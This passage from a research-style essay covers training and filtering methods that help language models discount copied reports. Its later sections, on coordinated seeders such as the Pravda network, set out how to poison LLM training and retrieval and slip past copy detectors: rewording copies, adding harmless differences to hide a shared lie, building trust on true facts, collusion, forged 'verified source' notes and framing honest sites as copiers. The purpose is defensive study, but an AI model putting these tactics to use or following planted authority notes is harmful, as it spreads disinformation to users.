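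Removing copies lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by about 10 points for Llama 3.2, because repetition had also made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims. The student model learned far fewer false claims about invented people. With phi4 as the judge, the rate at which the student learned these claims fell from 82% to 16% for exact copies and from 93% to 26% for rewrites.

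Together, the detectors linked 99.9% of the exact copies, but this result is partly circular because the researchers had originally found those chains with the same text detector. The text detector linked 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited themselves. The rewrites avoid this circularity because phi4 produced them without using the detectors. The text detector alone linked none of the rewrites, but adding the entity test raised the rate to 98.9% for plain rewrites and 87.8% for those with invented details. The detectors wrongly merged 12 of 1,038 independent chains.

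Removing copies had no real effect on collusion, because there were no copies to remove. But for Llama 3.2, it raised the share of accepted claims that were false under collusion from 23% to 30%, because the model accepted fewer true claims and just as many false ones.

These results are encouraging for copied and reworded lies, but the researchers planted the claims themselves and used only 20 sets of each kind of rewrite in total. Nobody has yet run the pipeline on false claims that spread naturally through the news.

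### A pilot for pretraining

The experiments above don't test whether weighting pretraining text by its sources makes a model's answers more accurate, but a fairly small pilot could. Like Wei and colleagues, a developer could insert documents about invented people into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and train a model with 1 billion parameters. A program would generate the documents as reports from invented outlets with known accuracies and copying links, so that the developer could calculate the exact probability of each disputed birthplace. Half of the copies would be verbatim and half reworded.

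A separate training run for each policy would be expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments during one training run and found negligible interactions between them. The pilot could likewise use a single run and randomly assign each invented person to one of six policies.

| Policy | Documents in the training text |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every report and every copy |
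| Ordinary deduplication | One per group of near-identical texts |
| Upweighting | The same, repeated according to the TxT360 weights |
| True chains | One per chain, using the known copying links |
| Detected chains | One per chain, using a detector's links |
| Vote | Documents for each town in proportion to its estimated probability |

With 1,500 people per policy and 64 documents of about 100 tokens each, the insertions would total 58 million tokens, or 0.06% of the corpus. Wei and colleagues inserted 80 million without reducing general performance. The developer should repeat the selected documents so that every person has the same total number. Otherwise, a policy that removes more text would look worse because the model had less to learn from. The developer should also spread the documents evenly through training and give each policy its own outlets. Source labels should be tested in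 a separate run, because a model that learned to use them might do the same with the other groups.

Sixty-four documents may not be enough. Bordt and Pawelczyk's 1.5-billion-parameter model answered only 25% of the relevant factual questions correctly, even though a program had adjusted how often the invented facts appeared. The developer should therefore first continue training an existing model on a smaller sample and adjust the number of documents until the model reliably learns undisputed birthplaces.

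The main measure would be the average squared difference between the model's probability for each town and the exact probability, tested on questions in new wordings. The developer should record the probability of every possible town, because comparing the true one with a single false one can mislead. As Krestnikov points out, a model that merely reproduces frequencies will give the true answer the higher probability whenever the errors are spread over several values. The developer should also report separate results for true claims with one source, true claims that appear only in a copied chain, and undisputed facts in the same documents. A standard set of benchmarks would show any general damage to the model's abilities.

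By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²⁰ for this model and corpus. If a graphics processor (GPU) performs 150 trillion operations a second, one run takes about 1,100 GPU-hours. Three runs with different random assignments would take about 3,300 GPU-hours and cost roughly $10,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Training a separate model for each policy, three times each, would cost about $60,000.

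If the true-chain policy did no better than ordinary deduplication, there would be little reason to search a whole corpus for reworded copies. If it did better but the detected-chain policy didn't, the detector would need improving. If the vote policy clearly beat both, developers would have a reason to estimate the probability of claims before training, at least for subjects with only a few sources.

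## Training the model to discount copies

A developer can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) to discount copies without changing the text it reads. This would help when no program processes the documents before the model reads them, for instance when a user pastes ten articles into a chatbot.

### Training away the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues had found that repeating tables overturned the source preferences of all 13 models, and they tried to remove that effect from one of the smallest, Gemma-3-4B. They used the original model as the teacher and kept it fixed. The student is the same model with about 16 million extra parameters, and training adjusts only those.

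Each training example consists of two prompts. The plain prompt contains two conflicting tables with named sources, and the repeated prompt shows one of those tables twice. The student has to match the teacher's answer to the plain prompt in both cases:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's answer a probability of 0.7 against a private person's. If the student also gives it 0.7 on the plain prompt but only 0.4 when the person's table appears twice, the first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15. Training reduces the second term by moving the student's probability back towards 0.7. A final 200 steps use only the first term, to preserve the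 original source preferences.

The researchers trained the model with newspapers and private persons as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. For the test, they also added a credibility prompt that told the model to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility before deciding. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

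| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the second row, the effect fell by 78.3%. These results come from using the training and the credibility prompt together, so they don't isolate the effect of the training. One run took less than an hour on a single graphics card.

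The student also inherits the teacher's preferences, sensible or not. All 13 models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that 13 models responded more to a source's popularity than to its reliability, although both effects were small.

A bigger problem is that the training examples contain no independent confirmation, so a student that ignored every table agreeing with an earlier one could reach a perfect score. Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would also have worked on their identical tables, and that they don't know whether the training carries over to other kinds of conflict, context or task in realistic settings.

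### Ignoring relays and responding to new evidence

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both parts of the problem in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Each prompt contains a yes-or-no question (such as whether a valve is open), a starting probability, and each observer's record of right and wrong measurements. Every report either describes a new measurement or is a relay, which cites an earlier report and states that its own author measured nothing.

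In one prompt, the starting probability is 0.65. Ava has been right 8 times and wrong twice, and Ben right 5 times and wrong once. A measurement by someone with c right and w wrong results multiplies the odds by (c + 1)/(w + 1), which is 3 for both. If every report is that the valve is open, the correct probabilities are as follows.

| Reports | Correct probability that the valve is open |
|---|---|
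| Ava's measurement | 0.85 |
| Ava's measurement, then Cleo's relay of it | 0.85 |
| Ava's measurement, then Ben's | 0.94 |
| Ava's measurement, Cleo's relay, then Ben's measurement | 0.94 |

(A second measurement by Ava would multiply the odds by only 2.5, because if Ava is less reliable than the record suggests, both measurements suffer.)

The researchers generated 4,000 such families of matched transcripts and trained on a loss with four parts:

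loss = answers + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order

The answers part compares the model's probability with the exact probability on transcripts without relays. The invariance part penalises any change in the model's log-odds when the added reports contain no new evidence about the question. The update part penalises any difference between the model's response to new evidence and the exact response, including when the evidence arrives after a series of relays. The order part penalises changes caused only by reordering the reports.

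For comparison, they trained the same models on only the answers part, with the same families and number of training steps. The results are averages over three runs, and the first two rows are in log-odds.

| | Qwen3-4B, answers only | Qwen3-4B, full loss | Phi-4-mini, answers only | Phi-4-mini, full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Error in the response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
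| Distinction between copy and new measurement (ideal: 1) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

A drift of 1.01 moves a probability from 0.85 to 0.94, as if another observer had checked the valve, while a drift of 0.09 moves it only to 0.86.

A model could also achieve low drift by ignoring all later reports. The last row tests for this by comparing two transcripts in which the same author reports the same result, once as a relay and once as a new measurement. A score of 1 means the model separates the two as much as it should, and 0 means it treats them alike. The fully trained models scored nearly 0.8. Their error after a single new measurement was also about the same as that of the comparison models (0.40 for both versions of Qwen), so they had not stopped updating.

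The answers-only models scored near zero because every additional report in their training was a new measurement, so they learned to treat any additional report as evidence. Training only on genuine corroboration can thus teach a model to count copies as evidence. The comparison also somewhat favors the full loss, because the researchers did not try training the answers-only models on the correct answers for relays as well.

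The update part matters too. In a single-run comparison on Qwen, adding only the invariance part reduced drift to 0.10 but left the error in response to new evidence at 0.59. Adding the update part and the transcripts it needs reduced that error to 0.41.

The training carried over well to new subjects, longer chains of relays, differently shaped networks of reports and new wordings, with the error below 0.2 in every case. But with starting probabilities and track records outside the training range, the error was 0.87 for Qwen and 0.90 for Phi, only slightly better than with answers-only training. The models seem better at deciding which reports to count than at judging how much each one is worth.

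Every prompt also correctly stated which reports were relays. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models, natural documents, or prompts with missing or false information about origins.

### Imitating a Bayesian calculation

A developer who wants a model to give calibrated probabilities can train it on the probability that the evidence supports or on the true answer. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a different task. A simulated user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model must infer the user's preferences and predict the next choice. One group of models learned from an assistant that always picked the right flight. The other group learned from a program that applied Bayes' rule to the user's choices so far, and that was often wrong in early rounds because it had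 seen few choices.

Training the models to imitate the fallible program worked better than training them on the right answers. After five rounds, Gemma 2 was right 76% of the time with imitation and 61% with the right answers, compared with 75% and 62% for Llama 3 and 68% and 53% for Qwen 2.5. Before training, all three scored 37% or 38%, close to chance. The program itself scored 81%. Imitation kept its advantage when the researchers tested the models on hotels and on real products from a web shop, although the advantage was smaller for the products.

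A likely reason is that the right flight often depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, while the program's guess depends only on information the model also has. Similarly, after one 65% report that the engineer was born in Lyon, the correct probability is 0.65 even if the report is true, and a model that learns to answer 1 becomes overconfident. With enough varied examples, training on true answers should also average out to 0.65, but each example gives a noisier training signal.

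Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the Gemma models from this experiment. The model trained on the program's guesses matched the program's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. When the first model differed from the program, it usually favoured the program's second choice. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from its internal activity, and changing those estimates partly changed its recommendations. This suggests that it learned some of the calculation as well as the answers, at least for flights.

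### Learning which sources to trust

These methods teach a model to weigh documents in a prompt. A few researchers have also studied whether a model can learn during training to absorb more from reliable sources.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about them. The training data also included statements that identified the aliases, each marked with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and statements with the other never did. In a second stage, the model saw only new statements about new aliases, marked with the same two tags. It later answered questions about the new aliases better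 when their statements had the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how much it learned from each source.

The effect was small, came from artificial data, and weakened when the model trained on more examples at a time. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and this result remains unexplained. Like Google's trust scores, the tags reflect only accuracy, so they can't teach a model to discount copies.

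Developers can give a model real source labels during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing the web domain before each document for the first 90% of training and omitting it for the last 10%, so the model also works without labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer-grained quality and topic labels do help. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at inferring from a short passage what kind of text it is reading. These results make labels worth trying in a separate run of the pretraining pilot, but faster training doesn't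 show that a model gives accurate sources more weight.

A model trained on labeled false claims may also believe them when the label is absent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that assert invented facts, such as the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. When the tag was absent, the model kept its old belief only at the lowest of three learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) and believed the false fact at the two higher rates.

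A model can also judge sources by track records given in the prompt. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train models to judge other AI agents by their past answers. A model with 4 billion parameters outperformed one with 30 billion that did not use this history.

### A training example

As Bara proved, identical reports can justify different conclusions, so a training example has to show where the reports came from. In the example below, the model must decide whether the engineer was born in Lyon or Geneva. The prompt gives both towns a starting probability of 0.5 and each outlet's own research an accuracy of 65%. All the reports name Lyon.

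| Version | Outlet A | Outlet B | Outlet C | Note in the prompt | Target for Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | Checked the parish register | – | – | None | 0.65 |
| Three copies | Checked the parish register | Credits Outlet A | Credits Outlet A | None | 0.65 |
| Three independent reports | Checked the parish register | Checked school records | Interviewed a sister | None | 0.87 |
| Copies with a false note | Checked the parish register | Credits Outlet A | Credits Outlet A | "Three separate investigations" | 0.65 |
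| Independent reports with a false note | Checked the parish register | Checked school records | Interviewed a sister | "All reprints of one story" | 0.87 |

In Huang and colleagues' terms, moving from one report to three copies should not change the log-odds, while moving to three independent reports should raise them by 1.24. The developer should also generate the same versions with Geneva as the answer, and with reports that disagree, so that the model can't score well by always favouring Lyon or the majority.

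The last two rows assume that the reports describe their own origins correctly and only the note can be wrong. If every note in the training set were true, a model could learn to follow the note and ignore the credits. Metales and colleagues tested models without this training. At one extreme, models ignored a one-source note, and at the other, they rejected every claim that came with it, so the training set should also include true versions of both notes.

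If the reports contain no credits, the model can't tell whether a note is false, so the right target depends on how often such notes are true. Suppose that 80% of notes claiming separate investigations are true and the other 20% accompany pure copies. If Lyon is right, the probability that all three outlets name Lyon is 0.8 × 0.65³ + 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.350. If Geneva is right, it is 0.8 × 0.35³ + 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.104. The target for Lyon is therefore 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.104), or 0.77.

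### Getting targets from data fusion

A program can write thousands of artificial examples like these, but they would lack the messy credits, partial rewrites and irrelevant detail of real pages. Data fusion could supply targets for examples built from real pages. The developer would estimate the sources' accuracy and copying across a large collection, pick disputed items, put the documents for each item in a prompt, and use the probability from the discounted vote as the target. In the earlier example with eight documents, the target for Lyon would be 0.81. None of the training experiments above used such targets.

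The prompt has to contain the evidence behind the target. A fusion program may detect copying from mistakes that two sites shared on hundreds of other items, which are missing from a prompt with only eight documents. The model would then have the same problem as a student of the all-knowing flight assistant, or would memorise which outlets to distrust. The developer can avoid both problems by including the estimated accuracies and copying links in the prompt and replacing the outlets' names with invented ones.

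The model would also learn the program's mistakes. Suppose the program treats a random fifth of copied groups as independent, so that their target is 0.87 instead of 0.65. If the model can't tell which examples are wrong, it will settle on the average, 0.69, which is fairly close to 0.65. Systematic mistakes are worse because the model can learn the pattern. If the program catches every verbatim copy but misses every rewrite, the model will learn 0.65 for verbatim copies and 0.87 for rewrites, and so will count rewrites as independent confirmation.

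If the program mistakes independent sources for copies, it would teach the model to ignore accurate sources that happen to agree. A developer should therefore check a sample of the copying links by hand, separately for verbatim copies, rewrites and unrelated reports. Artificial examples with exact targets can cover the cases that the program handles badly. The developer should also check the targets against claims with known answers, since about 80% of the claims with a target near 0.8 should be true.

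### Tests for a trained model

The type of source should vary first, so that a model trained on newspapers is tested on reports from government registers, podcasts or scientific papers, where it should give the same answers. It should also handle accuracies and starting probabilities it has not seen, on which Huang and colleagues' models did badly. Success within the training format is weak evidence that a model will generalize in these ways. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), which tests whether models revise a conclusion after losing some of the support for it, reports that fine-tuning helped substantially within the training domain but transferred only modestly to others.

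Testing whether a model recognizes copying, rather than just identical wording, takes two cases. When three outlets reword one story, the model's probability for the claim should stay at 0.65. When three outlets have checked different records, it should rise to 0.87, even if they happen to print the same sentence. A model that has learned to discount identical wording would fail both cases, so training should include copies in new words and independent reports in similar words.

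To test partial dependence, the tester can use the exact values Shao and colleagues calculated, such as 0.74 for three agreeing reports with a dependence of 0.3. A model trained only on pure copies and fully independent reports may treat these reports as pure copies and answer 0.65, or as fully independent and answer 0.87.

The tester should separately score whether the model still responds to real confirmation, because a model that always answered 0.65 would be right on every set of copies that named Lyon. As Huang and colleagues did, the tester should report how far the model's answer moves after new evidence as a fraction of how far it should move. The tester should then repeat the measurement with several relays before the new report.

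The untrained model should take the same tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already combine dependent reports with almost no error when the prompt gives them all the figures, so fine-tuning could hardly improve them in that case and might make them worse. It could help smaller, cheaper models more, and possibly larger ones when the prompt omits the figures.

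## How coordinated seeders can evade detection

Dong and colleagues tested their copy detector on bookstores and weather sites, most of which had little reason to hide their copying, unlike a coordinated seeder, who plants one claim on many sites so that it looks independently confirmed.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum traced the sites to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites get few visitors (one English-language site had 955 a month), so the nonprofit concluded that the network probably exists to influence language models.

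### Does the seeding work?

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes the first attempt to measure the effect. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt intended to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

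The 34% is probably too high for ordinary users, because a third of the prompts tried to elicit misinformation and NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with a caveat. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, add that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin claims, each more than once, and found that only 5% of the answers supported the false claim.

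Three studies from late 2026 used newer models. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, examined the sources that four AI assistants cited when asked about the Latvian parliamentary election. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a program that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine and put them to five leading models.

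| Study | Answers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | False claim repeated, with or without a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | False claim supported | 5% |
| GDI | 256 | Contested or false claim repeated, even if the answer rebutted it | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Source owned or influenced by a hostile state cited | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
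| Greene and Shapiro | nearly 90,000 | Answer aligned with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. GDI chose the topics on which chatbots were most likely to fail, and many of the answers it counted also cast doubt on the claim. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted citations, and the answers were generally factual. Greene and Shapiro probably come closest to measuring what a typical user sees, and they found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine. But the average can be low even if the rate is high on the few topics a seeder targets.

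The Latvian study also offers little evidence that covert networks are the main problem. The Pravda network made up only 1% of the hostile-state citations, while most of the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate didn't rise before the election either, so the researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

None of these studies varied the number of sites carrying a claim, so they can't show whether 150 copies persuaded a chatbot when one page would not have.

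Researchers know even less about the effect on training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. Llama 3.1 405B, the large open model that DFRLab tested, predates most of them. It could reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model won't necessarily memorize pages just because Common Crawl archived them.

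### Topics that few outlets cover

A seeder competes with hundreds of honest pages on a popular topic, but in what researchers call a data void, a topic that no reputable outlet covers, the planted pages may be all that a search finds. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda in 34 answers, nearly all of them to prompts about details too obscure for mainstream coverage.

GDI asked Mistral and Claude whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral gave four different answers across eight responses, ranging from "no evidence" to a plain yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defense Ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry. This is the right way to handle a copy chain, because the user learns that all the reports repeat one claim from an interested party.

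Fusion methods are especially vulnerable to false reports that a village has been captured, because they count votes for published values and articles rarely report that a village has not changed hands. A program that starts from even odds and finds one report with an accuracy of 0.6 gives the capture a probability of 0.6. If only one in twenty such rumours is true, the program should start from 0.05, and the same report should raise the probability to only about 0.07.

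A program can partly correct for this by treating silence as evidence, as the latent truth model does. Suppose an institute that maps the front line records 90% of captures and almost never records a false one. Its silence about a reported capture divides the odds that it happened by about ten, which lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.13. But a true story would lose just as much credibility if only one small local paper had covered it and a larger outlet that usually reports such events had missed it.

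Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, so data voids aren't the whole explanation. Even when good coverage exists, an assistant may be unable to retrieve it. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from an American think tank, cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages.

Developers can exclude known propaganda sites. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid, the number of matched answers whose search results included a listed site fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to show any effect. NewsGuard says blocking the Pravda sites may not be enough because the network keeps adding domains and the same claims are available from the outlets it copies.

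A copy discount should handle new domains better, since another copy in a known chain adds almost no corroboration. It might work quite well against the Pravda network. Many of the network's sites, such as those for Denmark and NATO, are subdomains of one address, so grouping them by registered domain would merge them. A seeder who knew how the detectors work could make the copies much harder to link.

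### Copies in new words

The simplest evasion is to reword the text, which defeats detectors that look for shared passages and also makes the copies more persuasive. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, wrote six passages for each question that supported the same false answer, enough to fill most of a list of ten search results. The model gave the false answer 4.0% of the time when the passages were identical and certain to reach it, and 22.8% of the time when they were worded differently.

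Comparing meanings or named entities catches many rewritten copies, but honest reports on the same topic also resemble each other. In Lee and Kim's benchmark, a near-duplicate filter caught every identical copy. To catch the last 14.2% of the varied copies, Lee and Kim had to make an embedding filter so strict that it flagged nine times as many legitimate pairs.

Another defence looks for documents that don't fit with the rest, without checking for copying. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a filter that compares how a model responds internally to each retrieved document and keeps the documents whose responses agree. Under two kinds of attack, the planted answer succeeded at most 11% of the time. But a filter that relies on consensus will probably fail in a data void, where most of the pages are planted and agree with each other.

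### Differences that cancel a shared error

The Bayesian test for copying doesn't depend on wording, but a seeder can still avoid giving it evidence. Two planted sites need to share only one error, the target claim. They can be accurate elsewhere and occasionally disagree on trivial details, as independent sites do. The table uses the figures from the earlier examples (an accuracy of 0.8, a copying rate of 0.8 and ten false values).

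| What the two sites publish | Calculation | Evidence for copying |
|---|---|---|
| The target claim only | 40 | 40 to 1 |
| The target and six shared truths | 40 × 1.2⁶ | 120 to 1 |
| The same, plus three differences | 40 × 1.2⁶ × 0.2³ | about even |
| The same, plus a second shared lie | 40² × 1.2⁶ × 0.2³ | 39 to 1 |

Three harmless differences are enough to cancel the evidence of copying from the shared error and six shared truths. If the starting probability of copying is 0.2, it ends at about 0.19, and ten such sites still count as 5.3 independent ones. The 40 to 1 ratio for the shared error also assumes that the program correctly classifies the target claim as false. If the planted sites win the vote, the program classifies the claim as true, and sharing it favours copying by only 1.2 to 1.

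Each new lie on the same sites needs two or three more differences to hide it (last row of the table), so a program that keeps long records can eventually expose sites that are used repeatedly. NewsGuard attributes 207 false claims to the Pravda network, and that many would be very hard to hide this way. But long records don't help against sites that a seeder uses once and abandons. Lowering the threshold for suspicion would catch more of those, but it would also flag honest sites that happened to make the same mistake.

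### Accuracy earned on harmless facts

A seeder can also make a site look reliable by copying 99 true facts from a good encyclopedia and adding one lie. A program would estimate the site's accuracy at about 0.99, which gives it 6.9 votes. The university archive in the earlier example has an accuracy of 0.9, which gives it 4.5 votes. If these are the only two sources for the engineer's birthplace, the program would choose the planted answer, Geneva, over Lyon and give it a probability of 0.91.

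Copy detection hardly helps, because two sites with an accuracy of 0.99 should agree on nearly everything even if neither copies the other. The 99 true claims they share favour copying from the encyclopedia by only 2.2 to 1, and the one claim on which they differ more than cancels that.

Researchers have studied this attack on crowdsourcing, in which many paid workers label the same items and a program estimates how reliable each worker is. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, attack the Dawid–Skene model, which describes each worker with two numbers much like sensitivity and specificity. Workers who always contradict the majority soon lose their influence. The attacker therefore chooses the false workers' labels to maximise

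number of items whose answer changes + λ × total estimated reliability of the false workers

where λ sets the importance of looking reliable. The best strategy is to agree with honest workers on items that the attacker couldn't overturn anyway and to lie about those where the vote is close. Miao and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the honest workers' labels. That is a strong assumption in crowdsourcing but a natural one on the web, where anyone can read what other sites have published.

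Seeders may need only a few attackers. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes a test in which 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers, the attack raised the average error of one truth-discovery method to 93.69, nearly half the length of the scale. Averages of numbers are probably easier to distort than votes between fixed answers. The paper proposes two defences, and both substantially reduced the errors. One of them uses a median of weighted averages, which extreme values affect less.

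For websites, the best defense is to stop counting facts that anyone can look up toward a site's accuracy. If a program ignores claims that more than 50 sources make, the planted site has almost no record left, so the program assigns it an average accuracy of, say, 0.8. Its vote drops to 3.7, and the archive outweighs it, giving Lyon a probability of 0.65. But a small local paper that mostly reports well-known facts also gets the average, even if its own reporting is excellent.

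A developer can also measure accuracy against a few seed sources that people have vetted. This makes it harder for planted sites to make each other look accurate, but the seed sources become targets themselves. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia, an obvious choice of seed, had cited Pravda sites. Vetting also favours large, established publishers in widely spoken languages, so a developer would have to deliberately look for good small outlets.

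### Collusion, and what reports alone can't reveal

Two sites can agree privately to publish the same false answer, such as Geneva, and each write its own article, so no shared passage or update history connects them. In the experiments by Metales and colleagues, a rule that required two separate chains accepted nearly all of these lies.

Better analysis of the reports alone can't solve this problem in general, and Bara's proof quantifies the unavoidable error. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time and give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The answer has a 0.70 probability of being correct if one source copied the other, and 0.845 if they worked independently. A program that sees only the reports must assign the same probability in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them.

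The error can grow much larger with more reports. In Bara's experiment with company memos, treating 32 reports from one memo as independent lowered the share of 95% intervals that contained the true revenue from 0.940 to 0.263. The drop depended on the shared source, not just the number of reports. With 16 reports, the share was 0.400 when they all came from one memo and 0.927 when each came from a different one.

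Bara also tested whether deduplication could recover the reports' origins. Each of 200 invented companies had four reports, based on either one memo or four. A program replaced each report's explanation with template text, in either similar or varied wording, and a deduplicator grouped the explanations by their embeddings. Varying the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. At a threshold chosen to balance the errors, the deduplicator merged 62% of pairs with different origins but similar wording, and separated 85% of pairs with the same origin but different wording.

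The templates ignored the content of the reports, so the explanations contained almost no clue to their origin, and this kind of failure was almost certain. The test represents a seeder who has complete control over the wording. Ordinary rewrites usually keep names and figures, so the entity test caught most of them.

Evidence from outside the reports is the only general defense against collusion. Common owners, shared advertising accounts, and a history of publishing the same unusual claims within minutes of each other can reveal coordination. But it took a government agency to trace the Pravda network to its operator, and ownership records are missing for many sites. These signals also connect honest outlets, such as local papers that share an owner but employ separate reporters.

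### Forged origins

Bara points out that once a program gives independent sources more weight, sources gain by hiding what they have in common. They can also claim an authority they don't have. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was unaffected. The researchers also varied the wording for the five open-weight models, and found that a hedged suggestion had the least effect and "verified" the most. Most models were swayed less by a user who claimed to be an expert than by the supposed source, so training a model not to flatter users doesn't solve this problem.

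Organisations can forge their credentials too. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test of five models by the British think tank Demos. Demos asked them about 50 claims from articles by a fake human rights organisation, which the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group had founded. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. In another 30.9%, they discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that the test had used a retired model available only to developers.

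Kumar and Chopra partly suppressed the effect by removing a pattern of internal activity associated with endorsement by a source. This reduced agreement with the wrong source by 65 to 80 percentage points in three open-weight models. Removing a second, separately identified pattern reduced such agreement in four of the five open-weight models, with no detectable loss on two tests of general ability. But a model that ignores every endorsement would also ignore genuine ones, so removing these patterns can't replace checking endorsements.

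It is safer for the program to identify sources from web addresses and its own records, and to treat a document's description of itself as just another claim. It can be less strict with statements that reduce a page's weight, because a site has more to gain by claiming its own investigation than by admitting that it reprinted an agency story. But if the program treats reprints as being as accurate as the agency, it needs to check these admissions too, because a seeder could falsely attribute a lie to a respected agency.

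Authenticated provenance would make such checks easier. A publisher can sign an article cryptographically, so that a program can verify who issued it and which earlier documents it cites. Bara suggests also letting outlets prove that they used different sources without naming them, which would matter to journalists with confidential informants. But a signature doesn't show that a document is true, and a seeder can create two separate fake documents and sign both. Small outlets and old archives are also the least likely to have signatures, so requiring them would discard much honest evidence.

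### Making honest sources look like copiers

A seeder can exploit copy detection to get honest sites' articles removed. Suppose an honest site publishes an article that names Lyon, and a seeder copies the whole article to a planted site but changes the town to Geneva. A text detector links the two. If a program then keeps only the earliest-dated document in each chain of copies, and the planted page has a false earlier date, the program keeps the altered copy and deletes the original.

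The seeder can also publish a page that combines passages from two independent articles. Each article matches the planted page, so a program that joins all matching pairs puts all three in one chain and counts the two honest reports as one.

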